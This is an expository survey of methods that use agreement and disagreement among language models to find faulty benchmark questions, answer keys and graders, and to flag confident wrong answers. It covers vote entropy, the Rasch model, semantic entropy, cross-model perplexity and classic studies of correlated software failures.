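In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in fifteen older benchmarks that cover mathematics, logic, tables, reading, common sense and pictures. Many developers had blamed bad labels for the remaining errors once the best models scored about 90% to 95% on such benchmarks, and had stopped using them. Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several leading models of early 2025 and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that contradicted themselves, allowed several answers or lacked necessary information. One arithmetic problem, for example, contradicts itself by starting with ten cattle stalls and ending with twenty.

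They expected good models to disagree often with the answer key when the key is wrong, and to disagree with each other when the question is badly written. Vote entropy can detect only disagreement between models, so it misses a wrong key when the models agree with each other, as with the lemon labelled "lime".

Their screen covers both patterns. If the key allows only one answer, at least one of any two models that disagree counts as wrong. The screen therefore flags every question with a vote entropy above zero, plus every question on which the models agree on an answer other than the key. The expectation is plausible, but the published counts don't test it because they combine all patterns of votes.

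The table gives the counts for four of the benchmarks. GSM8K and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems, DROP tests reading comprehension, and MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam. The last column shows the share of an average model's errors that the clean-up removed.

| Benchmark | Questions in the sample | Badly written | Wrong key | Faulty in total | Model errors due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
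| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 9% | 48% |
| SVAMP | 300 | 27 | 3 | 10% | 77% |
| DROP | 250 | 41 | 6 | 19% | 77% |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 0.7% | 5% |

The paper's introduction gives GSM8K's error rate as 5%, but these counts come to 9%. The higher figure is probably more accurate, since a later set of annotations from the same project marks 88 of 997 GSM8K questions (8.8%) as invalid.

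In the fourteen benchmarks with both counts, Vendrow and colleagues found 310 badly written questions and only 26 wrong answer keys, so checking the keys alone would have missed most of the faults. In the fifteenth, VQA v2.0, which consists of questions about pictures, they removed 352 of the 600 questions they sampled. One was whether a baby has socks on, which is impossible to tell from the picture.

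All these counts are lower bounds, because the screen can't flag a bad question if every model gives the answer in the key. This happens, for example, when all the models read an ambiguous question the way its author did. The GSM8K results suggest that the gap could be large. An average model missed 10.1 of the 300 original questions and 5.2 after the clean-up, so it missed only about five of the 27 faulty questions and matched the key on the other 22 or so. Adding models makes it more likely that at least one will depart from the key, unless they all guess the author's meaning in the same way.

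### Which models get the question right

Counting disagreement ignores which models are on each side. Suppose ten models answer a question and five get it right. If these are the five strongest models, the question is probably just hard. If they are the five weakest, the question or its answer key is likely to be wrong. The split between right and wrong answers has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases.

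Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, built a method on this difference. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each question, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then they assume that a model's total score tells us everything the answers can tell us about its ability. From this they derive the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

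P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *z*)))

where *θ* is the ability of the model and *z* the difficulty of the question. For every question, the probability of a right answer rises with ability. For a model of known ability, the results on two questions are independent, so any covariance between them across models comes from the two probabilities. Both probabilities rise with *θ*, so their covariance can't be negative. Models that get one question right should therefore tend to get the others right too, and a question that runs against this tendency is suspicious.

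One example comes from AIR-Bench, a set of harmful requests for testing whether models behave safely. A prompt in heavy slang asks for a story about a scheming "bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman. Models that wrote about literal birds scored better than models that understood the slang.

Truong and colleagues tested three versions of the score on GSM8K, using the 88 known faults. All three found the faults much faster than two simpler methods, the variance of the models' predictions and Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The comparison with variance may be the closest thing to a test of entropy on questions that people have checked. If *p* is the share of models that are right, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Like the entropy of the right–wrong split, it peaks when *p* is one half and falls equally on both sides, so the two measures rank questions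 in the same order. If Truong and colleagues calculated the variance from right and wrong answers, as the rest of their method suggests, this entropy would also have found the faults more slowly than their three scores. Vote entropy over the models' actual answers might do better or worse, because it also depends on whether the wrong models all give the same answer.

In the main test, experts read the fifty questions ranked most suspicious by one of the three scores in each of nine benchmarks. The highest share of faulty questions in any benchmark was 84%, or 42 of the 50.

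The definition of a fault is also wider here, because it includes grading errors. In one GSM8K problem about ice cream, the grading software accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Such errors are very common in the GSM8K results that Truong and colleagues used. They had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 questions, checked its work, and found about 30 faulty questions, roughly 28 of them because of grading. By this definition, a GSM8K question picked at random would therefore be faulty about 30% of the time. About 98% of the questions that o1 called invalid were faulty, but most of that task was recognising that two ways of writing a number are equivalent.

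On GSM8K, the expert also found 16 faulty questions that the earlier revision had missed. This fits the warning that the earlier counts were lower bounds, though some of the 16 may be grading errors, which Vendrow and colleagues did not count.

The method needs many models. Its precision on GSM8K rose with the number of models and the number of organisations that built them, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. They had between 40 and 91 per benchmark, collected from a public leaderboard. Many of these models have similar designs and training data, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The central assumption can also fail on a sound question. If a benchmark tests two skills and the models that are good at one are bad at the other, models that do well on most of the questions may do worse on a question that tests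 the rarer skill, even though nothing is wrong with it.

### Models that agree on an answer outside the key

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, allow a similar check. In October 2026, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues applied it to MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 four-option questions, in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*. They reused saved answers from three models, InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano. On 134 questions (8.9%), all the answers that the software could read chose the same option, which differed from the answer key. All three models gave readable answers to 117 of these questions, and two models did for the other 17.

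The vote entropy of all 134 is zero, so sorting by it would put them last, next to the easiest questions.

Nobody has reviewed the 134 questions, and Degtiarev and colleagues call them only candidates. When two of their models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. Shuffling the answers, so that they no longer belong to the same question, lowers this to 26% to 27%. Two models that guessed independently among the three wrong options would match only a third of the time. The same wrong options evidently attract different models, so a unanimous answer that differs from the key may be a shared mistake. In an example from Vendrow and colleagues, a sentence describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it "because it got full of ink", and most of their models wrongly answered that "it" was the pen.

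Degtiarev and colleagues note that 8.9% is of the same order as the error rate another team found by having people relabel MMStar. This is weak support, because two lists of suspicious questions can be equally long but overlap little, as the two relabellings of ImageNet showed.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, ran into the same difficulty with seven language models while comparing ways to reduce the compute used for reasoning. To make sure that bad labels hadn't distorted the result, they flagged 140 questions in five benchmarks, mostly hard exams, either because the models conflicted with the answer key or after manual review. The share of flagged questions follows the models' average accuracy exactly.

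| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | 49% | 66 of 500 |
| SuperGPQA | 66% | 49 of 500 |
| MMLU-Pro | 86% | 20 of 500 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 88% | 4 of 198 |
| MedQA | 95% | 1 of 500 |

Wrong answer keys lower measured accuracy, so some relationship is inevitable. But on MedXpertQA, the flagged questions are at most about a quarter of those an average model misses, and the simplest explanation is that hard questions produce more shared mistakes. Wang and colleagues checked three GPQA-Diamond questions by hand and found independent support for the key being wrong in one, ambiguity in another and a repeated wrong option in the third.

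They conclude that agreement among all seven models on another option "is not evidence of a label error". This is a little too strong, because a unanimous miss in ImageNet raised the chance of a wrong label from 11% to 61%, so it can be good evidence. Its strength depends on how often the models share a mistake when the answer key is right, and nobody has measured this for the 140 questions or for MMStar's 134.

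Questions with only two possible answers are the worst case. If two models are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they must give the same answer, so their agreement adds no information. Suppose three models each miss 30% of questions independently, so all three are wrong on 2.7% of questions. With four options and random choices among the wrong ones, they will agree on a wrong option on only 0.3% of questions. With yes-or-no questions, they will agree on the wrong answer for all 2.7%, nine times as often.

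Degtiarev and colleagues tried their software on HallusionBench, a set of 951 yes-or-no questions about images. The check for unanimous answers didn't work because it looks for option letters rather than yes or no. A second check, which compares a model's accuracy with and without the image, ran but was no better than chance at predicting which questions the benchmark's makers had designed to require the image (AUROC 0.49).

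The audit also shows that a processing error can easily hide this kind of conflict. An early version of the software filled in some of the models' answers from the answer key. Fixing this multiplied the number of unanimous conflicts by eleven.

### How the base rate affects the yield

A screen that finds many errors in one benchmark may find almost none in another, even if the models detect errors equally well in both. The screen's precision (the share of flagged questions that are faulty) depends heavily on the base rate (the share of all questions that are faulty).

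A benchmark of problems from physics PhD qualifying exams is an extreme example. *PHYSICS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), in a version revised in October 2026, describes several rounds of checking by AI agents. In the main audit, one agent solved each problem without seeing the reference answer, and another compared the two answers. This led to corrected reference answers for 245 of the 1,034 problems now in the benchmark.

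The team then screened for disagreement using two models from the same developer, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B. They listed the 301 reference answers that both models missed, according to the automatic grader. On 168 of these, the two models gave the same answer. The agents worked out 157 of the 168 again from scratch and proposed 8 errors, and a second verifier confirmed 6. The yield was 3.8%, compared with 61% for the ImageNet labels that all 66 classifiers rejected.

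To see how much of this difference comes from the base rate, we can rewrite the identity used for ImageNet in terms of odds. As before, *π* is the base rate, *c* the screen's recall and *θ* its precision. If *e* is the share of sound questions that the screen flags,

θ / (1 − θ) = [π / (1 − π)] × (c / e)

The odds that a flagged question is faulty equal the odds for the whole benchmark multiplied by *c*/*e*, which is how many times more likely the screen is to flag a faulty question than a sound one. This ratio is the only part of the formula that depends on the screen, and it is about 12.5 for the 66 ImageNet classifiers.

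We can make a rough estimate for the physics screen. The agents checked 157 answers from 122 problems and found 6 problems (4.9%) with a wrong reference answer. After the screen, a final review of answers that all five leading models had missed removed 75 more problems, including 27 with a wrong reference answer. At least 33 of the roughly 1,110 problems (3%) therefore had a wrong reference answer when the screen began, so the rate the agents found was at most about 1.7 times the overall rate.

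The next table shows the yield at both ratios.

| Share of questions that are faulty | Yield if the ratio is 1.7 | Yield if the ratio is 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 35% | 80% |
| 10% | 16% | 58% |
| 3% | 5% | 28% |
| 1% | 2% | 11% |

Before the main audit, about 24% of the problems had a wrong reference answer. If this weak screen had been used then, about one in three of the problems it flagged might have been faulty. The share might have been higher, since the audit presumably removed the easiest errors to spot. A low yield after a thorough audit is therefore partly good news, because it means few errors are left.

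But the base rate only partly explains the low yield. At a ratio of 12.5, the screen would have yielded 28% even after the audit. Two related models that struggle with hard physics probably share many mistakes, which makes *e* large. The agents also kept the original reference whenever the dispute was about interpretation or convention, so an ambiguous problem didn't count as an error. The final review was less strict, and 27 of the 75 problems it removed had an ambiguous question or answer.

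The results of Vendrow and colleagues' clean-up of older benchmarks follow the same formula. In the MMLU sample, 0.7% of the questions were faulty, and they caused 5% of an average model's errors. In SVAMP, the figures were 10% and 77%. GSM8K had almost as many faulty questions as SVAMP, but they caused only 48% of the errors. This difference comes mainly from *c*, since an average model missed about half of SVAMP's faulty questions and less than a fifth of GSM8K's.

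### Is the question, the grader or the model at fault?

When faulty questions are common enough, one strong model's failures are a useful screen on their own. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-graded the failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The original graders had rejected its answers to 250 of 502 questions in four benchmarks. The physicists attributed 143 of these rejections (57%) to the question or reference answer, 95 (38%) to the grader and only 12 (5%) to the model.

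| Benchmark | Answers rejected | Question or reference at fault | Grader at fault | Model at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

The share of flagged questions that are faulty ranges from 23% for PHYBench to 88% for HLE-Physics, and much of the difference comes from the graders. PHYBench's grader compares the form of two formulas, so it gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) when the reference was the equal expression √6*P*/18. Such questions end up on the reviewer's list even though the question and reference are sound. Fixing the grader first would have removed 40 of the 56 PHYBench cases from review.

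Checking only the questions that a strong model fails still misses many faulty ones. For a fifth benchmark, on condensed matter theory, the physicists read all 50 questions, whether or not the model had failed them, and found faults in 30. GPT-5.6-Sol had failed all four attempts on only 14 of the 50, so a screen based on those failures would have missed at least 16 of the 30 faulty questions. A typical fault in these expert-written benchmarks is a missing convention or assumption, and a model that fills it in as the author intended will match the answer key.

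The physicists often disagreed with each other too. Two reviewers judged 196 of the 250 rejected answers and disagreed about what was at fault in 56 of them (29%). A third review settled these cases. In 34 of them, one reviewer blamed the question or reference and the other blamed the grader. In 19, one blamed the question or reference and the other blamed the model. In the remaining 3, one blamed the grader and the other blamed the model.

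Of the 56 disputes, 53 (27% of all cases with two reviewers) were about whether the benchmark's own material was faulty, while only 22 (11%) were about whether the model had made a mistake. The finding that the model was rarely at fault is therefore more secure than the division of faults between the benchmark and its grader. The reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have somewhat inflated their agreement.

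One UGPhysics question shows how such disputes can arise. It asks whether a particle on a spring can return to its equilibrium position faster if the damping is below a critical value. The reference answer is "No" and the model answered "yes". The reviewer judged the model correct, because critical damping is the fastest way to settle without overshooting but not always the fastest way to reach the position. The reviewer added that the question's writer may have intended "without overshoot" but omitted it. Someone who read the question that way could reasonably accept the reference answer and mark the model wrong.

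This also affects how reliable the 84% figure from Truong and colleagues is. They used one or two experts for most of their benchmarks, and a different expert might have accepted some of the questions theirs rejected.

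## Can a second model reveal a confident wrong answer when no reference answer exists?

Someone who asks a chatbot a new question has no reference answer to argue about, unlike the physicists who re-graded GPT-5.6-Sol. The simplest check is to see how unsure the model is, but this misses answers that are confident and wrong. A second model may expose such an error if it doesn't make the same one.

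### Why a model's own entropy misses confident errors

Language models write answers as sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), so they can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the capital of France. It answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" three times. If each wording counts as a different answer, the entropy is 1.57 bits, even though all ten responses mean the same thing.

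*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) solves this by grouping the answers before calculating the entropy. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, as judged by another language model or a specialised program. The entropy of the groups, called semantic entropy, is 0 bits in the Paris example. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, its mean AUROC for finding wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy based on the probabilities of the exact wordings. The grouping can go wrong. For a question about when a television service had launched, the software treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. Results also vary a lot by task. For two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports AUROCs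 for semantic entropy between 0.57 and 0.85 across benchmarks.

Semantic entropy helps detect errors that change from one attempt to the next. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that sometimes names the right target for the drug sotorasib and sometimes a target whose name differs by one letter. If the model gave the same wrong target every time, its semantic entropy would be zero no matter how many answers were drawn. They say the method doesn't help with such systematic errors.

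Confident errors are not rare. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied questions that a model answers correctly when asked directly but gets wrong when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. Depending on the setting, 9% to 43% of these errors had high certainty. An earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), includes examples with both low semantic entropy and high probability. These are all errors on questions the model can answer correctly, so they don't include confident errors about things it never learned.

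### Pooling several models' answers by meaning

The most direct remedy is to group the answers of several models together. *CUSP* (Yu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) asks each model the same question ten times, groups all the answers by meaning and treats the share of a model's answers in each group as its probability for that meaning. The usual formulas then give the entropy of the models' average distribution and the disagreement term. If one model always answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 and another always answers 1941, each has a semantic entropy of zero, but their average distribution has an entropy of 1 bit.

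Yu and colleagues tested groups of three vision-language models on 600 questions about pictures. Of the scores they compared, the entropy of the average, scaled from 0 to 1, was best at finding errors among small open models (AUROC 0.764) and large open models (0.906). Among six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the disagreement term was best (0.819), and the entropy of the average did slightly worse than vote entropy.

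As groups of small models grew from two to eight, AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.840 for the entropy of the average but fell from 0.709 to 0.588 for the disagreement term. Yu and colleagues explain that the disagreement term measures conflict rather than error.

These were multiple-choice questions, whose answers are easy to group by meaning. The method worked less well when three models described pictures in free text and another model used the descriptions to answer 100 questions. The entropy of the average predicted the final errors with an AUROC of at most 0.619. Some of those errors could have come from the answering model, which can draw the wrong conclusion even from consistent descriptions.

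### Measuring a second model's surprise

Drawing ten answers from every model is expensive. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a single answer, and the second model doesn't write anything. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The first model answers the question, choosing the most probable token at each position.
2. The second model receives the question followed by that answer. In one pass, it calculates a probability for every possible token at each position of the answer.
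3. A formula turns these probabilities into a score, and a high score suggests that the first model's answer is wrong.

They propose two formulas for the last step. Let *T* be the number of tokens in the answer, *aₜ* the token that the first model wrote at position *t*, and *qₜ(w)* the probability that the second model gives to token *w* there, based on the question and the earlier part of the answer. Then

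cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σₜ ln *qₜ(aₜ)*)

cross-model entropy = −(1/*T*) Σₜ Σ_w *qₜ(w)* ln *qₜ(w)*

Cross-model perplexity measures surprise, so it is high when the second model gives low probabilities to the tokens the first model wrote. Its logarithm has the same form as the label-based score −log₂ *p̄(y)*, with the first model's answer in place of the recorded label. Someone checking a benchmark could therefore use the second model to score the answer key's entry instead of the first model's answer. Gorbett and Jana suggest using cross-model perplexity to pick out hard or ambiguous training examples, but they only test how well it finds a model's wrong answers.

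Cross-model entropy is the entropy of the second model alone, averaged over the positions in the first model's answer. The entropy at a given position doesn't depend directly on which token the first model chose there. If the answer is a single token, as on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the second model's entropy is calculated before it has seen any of the answer, so the score measures only its uncertainty about the question.

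One score can rise while the other falls. Suppose the first model answers "1942" to the question about the war, and treat the year as one token. If the second model gives 1941 a probability of 0.98 and 1942 a probability of 0.02, the cross-model perplexity is 1/0.02 = 50, but the entropy is only 0.14 bits. If it gives each year a probability of 0.5, the perplexity drops to 2 and the entropy rises to 1 bit. Perplexity is better at catching errors that the second model would not make, while entropy is better at identifying questions that are also difficult for the second model.

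### Results for the two scores

Gorbett and Jana tested pairs drawn from seven small models, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, on up to 2,000 questions per benchmark. In every pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the first. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.727 over 15 pairs, compared with 0.595 for the first model's own entropy, and did better in 12 of them. The difference was clearest for OLMo-7B with Qwen-7B as the second model, where OLMo's own entropy detected its errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.503) and cross-model perplexity reached 0.896.

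Results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, were mixed. With a supporting passage, cross-model entropy was slightly better on average than the first model's own entropy (0.743 against 0.732), but cross-model perplexity was clearly worse (0.656). Without a passage, the first model's entropy was the best of the four single-answer scores, at 0.779. The first model's entropy or perplexity beat both cross-model scores in 6 of 14 pairs with the passage and 6 of 15 without it.

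Cross-model perplexity did worst when Mistral-7B answered with a passage supplied and Qwen-7B was the second model. Its AUROC was 0.421, so Mistral's correct answers tended to have higher perplexity under Qwen than its wrong ones, while Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.847. Differences in wording may be one reason, since a correct answer of "America" has high perplexity if the second model gives "the United States" a much higher probability.

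Someone without reference answers would also have to choose between perplexity and entropy in advance. Perplexity did far better on MMLU but worse on TriviaQA with a passage, so the wrong choice can lose most or all of the gain.

On GSM8K, the arithmetic word problems, the gain was modest. Cross-model perplexity reached 0.623 and cross-model entropy 0.621, against 0.584 for the first model's own entropy. Long answers may be part of the reason. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens and the second model assigns each a probability of 0.9. The perplexity is 1.11. If one token is instead a wrong number assigned a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises only to 1.15.

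But scoring only the final number lowered the mean AUROC from 0.663 to 0.618 in a test with eight pairs. The second model scores that number after processing the working that leads to it, so it may assign a high probability to a wrong result.

### Costlier checks

Gorbett and Jana also compared their scores with other methods that need no reference answer. The table shows mean AUROCs for pairs whose second model was more than five percentage points more accurate than the first.

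| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's own entropy | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Asking the second model whether the answer is correct | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers from the first model | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
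| Second model writes its own answer, and the two are compared | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

Checking whether the two models' written answers match beat both cross-model scores on every benchmark. This check is vote entropy with two voters, which is 0 bits if the answers match and 1 bit if they don't. Because the score has only two values, its AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it doesn't flag. On GSM8K, that average was about 90%. The method suits arithmetic because wrong answers match less often there than on MMLU, where each question has only four options.

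Some of the GSM8K pairs make the task too easy. Llama-1B solves 37% of the problems and Qwen-7B solves 90%, so anyone who can run Qwen on every problem would do better to use its answers. OLMo-7B is a more informative case because it solves 84%, which is close to Qwen's accuracy. Comparing its answers with Qwen's gave an AUROC of 0.916, against 0.751 for OLMo's own entropy and 0.879 for its semantic entropy.

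Scores based on the probabilities of an existing answer take less compute. The second model can calculate those probabilities in one pass, but it needs a pass for each token to write a new answer. The difference matters to a company that wants to check every reply and send only the doubtful ones to a larger model. It matters much less for a one-time check of a benchmark with a few thousand questions, where it would be better to let the second model write its own answers.

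*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a wrong code translation that had been accepted without any sign of trouble. The testers found the error when they tried another model for cost reasons and the two models disagreed on that piece of code. They treat such a disagreement as a reason to run a stronger check.

### Comparing answers by similarity

Exact comparison doesn't work for translations or sentence-long answers. Hamidieh and colleagues instead convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculate how similar the lists are, with 1 for identical answers. The subtraction described earlier then takes this form:

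own inconsistency = 1 − average similarity among the first model's answers

total = 1 − average similarity between the first model's answers and the other models' answers

epistemic term = total − own inconsistency

They describe the total as the sum of the other two quantities. The first model's inconsistency cancels out in that sum, so the total measures only how far that model's answers are from the other models' answers.

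Suppose two models each answer twice when asked for the capital of Australia, and the names of two different cities have a similarity of 0.3. As in the published formula, the first model's answers are also paired with themselves.

| First model | Second model | Own inconsistency | Epistemic term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, Sydney | Canberra, Canberra | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sydney, Melbourne | Canberra, Canberra | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
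| Canberra, Sydney | Canberra, Canberra | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Sydney, Sydney | Sydney, Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the first model is confidently wrong. Its own inconsistency is zero, so only the epistemic term indicates a possible error. In the third row, the epistemic term is zero even though one of the two answers is wrong, because the first model's answers differ from each other as much as they differ from the second model's. In the last row, both models make the same error.

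The first row would have the same scores if the models swapped answers, even though the first model would then be right. Using several other models helps tell the two cases apart if most of those models are right.

### Ten answers from one model or two from each of five

Asking more models usually means collecting more answers, so an improvement could come from the extra answers alone. To control for this, Hamidieh and colleagues used ten answers for each measure. They measured own inconsistency from ten answers by one model and the total from two answers by each of five models. The five models came from different developers and had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each took a turn as the first model on 100 questions from each of ten datasets, and a larger model judged whether its answers were correct.

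The next table shows averages over the five models for seven of the tasks. The last two columns give accuracy when the system declines to answer the 20% of questions with the highest scores.

| Task | AUROC, own inconsistency | AUROC, epistemic term | AUROC, total | Accuracy on the other 80%, own inconsistency | Accuracy on the other 80%, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 66.2% | 69.2% |
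| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| German–English translation | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| NQ-open (real search queries) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 57.2% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 75.0% | 73.0% |

The total has the highest AUROC on every task in the table. The epistemic term alone is often close to chance, so it can supplement a measure of the model's own inconsistency but is a poor replacement for it. The gain is smallest on TruthfulQA, where correct answers can differ widely.

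The gains in accuracy are small, and accuracy falls on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. With 80 questions left for each of five models, one percentage point is four answers, so several of these differences could be chance. Hamidieh and colleagues also average the error rate over every possible share of questions answered. By that measure, the total was best on all ten tasks, and on HotpotQA it lowered the average from 0.304 to 0.206. Since using the total barely changes the results when the system answers 80% of the questions, most of the benefit must come when the system answers far fewer.

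A model's own inconsistency still had a lower AUROC than the total when it was measured over more answers. In a separate run on TriviaQA, own inconsistency over 20 answers had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.84, depending on the model. The total had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 with one answer from each of the five models.

Hamidieh and colleagues also sorted the answers from all the datasets by how inconsistent the model's own answers were and split them into thirds. In the most consistent third, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic terms than correct ones, and the difference shrank in the other two. The difference was still significant among the most consistent 5%, where a model's own answers give almost no sign of an error. Some earlier methods use a second model only when the first is uncertain, so they would miss these errors.

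Part of this pattern follows from the subtraction. When a model is fully consistent, nothing is subtracted, so the epistemic term equals the total. For an inconsistent model, the subtraction removes much of the difference from other models, as in the third row of the Australian example. The finding is therefore less surprising, but it is just as useful because semantic entropy misses confident errors.

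### Does the second model need to be different or better?

Gorbett and Jana tested whether their score works better when the second model is much more accurate than the first. On MMLU, the accuracy gap had almost no correlation with the AUROC of cross-model perplexity (0.12). They conclude that a model of similar size from another developer is enough for this kind of task. On TriviaQA with a passage, the correlation was 0.63, which suggests that the second model needs knowledge that the first one lacks. GSM8K showed no clear trend.

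The individual pairs don't support the MMLU conclusion well. A gap can be large because the second model is good or because the first is poor, and the correlation doesn't separate the two cases. The next table arranges the same 15 AUROCs by first model, with each model's accuracy in brackets.

| First model | Own entropy | Qwen-7B (72%) | Llama-8B (62%) | OLMo-7B (56%) | Llama-1B (43%) | Qwen-0.5B (42%) |
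|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-270M (24%) | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.71 | | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-0.5B (42%) | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.75 | | 0.58 | |
| Llama-1B (43%) | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.82 | | | |
| Mistral-7B (56%) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.58 | | |
| OLMo-7B (56%) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.82 | | | |
| Llama-8B (62%) | 0.65 | 0.69 | | | | |

For a given first model, the two most accurate second models always did better than the weaker ones. Models of similar size can still differ in ability, as Qwen-7B is about 15 points more accurate than OLMo-7B. Mistral and OLMo are equally accurate and come from different developers, but OLMo's surprise (0.58) did much worse than Mistral's own entropy (0.72). Across MMLU and both versions of TriviaQA, five pairs had an accuracy gap of five points or less, and in four of them the first model's own entropy or perplexity beat both cross-model scores.

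A second model from a different developer does not always work better. Llama-1B's errors on MMLU were easier to find with Llama-8B than with Qwen-7B, although Qwen-7B is more accurate and comes from another developer. A related model may be less likely to assign an answer low probability just because of its wording.

Hamidieh and colleagues provide better evidence that diversity matters, because their five models were of similar size and the total still beat each model's own inconsistency on average. The gains were smaller when they replaced the other developers' models with copies of the first model whose weights they had changed slightly at random. On TriviaQA, the total helped even when the first model was Qwen2.5-32B and the others had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Strength also mattered, because when Mistral-7B was the first model and only one other was added, a smaller model helped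 on TriviaQA but larger ones helped more.

He and colleagues also found that labels varied much more between models from different providers than between models from the same provider. Labels varied relatively little when they prompted a language model to imitate different experts.

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, kept the first model fixed and changed only the second, which avoids the problem with the correlation. (Their "cross-model entropy" is the logarithm of cross-model perplexity, not the cross-model entropy defined above.) They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to write answers with lower perplexity under a second model, then had two other language models compare its answers with the original model's. The trained version won 56% of the comparisons when the second model had random weights, 63% when it was a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 70%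 when it was a much larger Gemma model. Replacing the copy with a Qwen model three times its size brought no further gain. The experiment measured which answers the judges preferred, not how many errors the second model found, but it suggests that the second model's ability and its difference from the first both contribute.

*Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) uses one model to translate laboratory instructions for a robot and another to check the result. It similarly attributes the benefit to the checker's ability to find faults, and not only to its being a different model. The safest second model is therefore one from another developer that is also clearly better at the task. If no better model is available, the results with Qwen2.5-32B suggest comparing the first model's answers with those of several weaker models instead of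 relying on the surprise of one.

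## How independent are independently trained models?

Software engineers faced the problem of shared errors in the 1980s, when some proposed having several programmers each write a version of the same program, running all the versions, and using the answer that most of them gave. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same input only about three times in a million.

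### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. Each version first had to pass a test on 200 typical inputs, which differed between versions so that the test wouldn't filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million inputs generated to resemble real use.

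The programs were very reliable. An average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and six versions never failed. But several versions failed on the same input much more often than expected, and the test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

According to figures in Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, at least two versions in a group of three failed on about 40 inputs per million, on average. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on at most 1.5 inputs per million. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, rather than the factor of nearly 500 expected under independence.

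Some versions failed on the same inputs even though they contained different mistakes, in unrelated parts of the code. Knight and Leveson attributed these shared failures to what the programs had to compute for those inputs.

Knight and Leveson's critics, mainly Algirdas Avizienis and his former students, blamed the result on how the student programmers had developed the programs. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA-led group had reached the same conclusion with 20 programs, using a development method close to the one the critics recommended. They claimed only that independence had failed for their own problem, but that was enough to show that working separately doesn't guarantee independence.

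### Images that every classifier gets right or wrong

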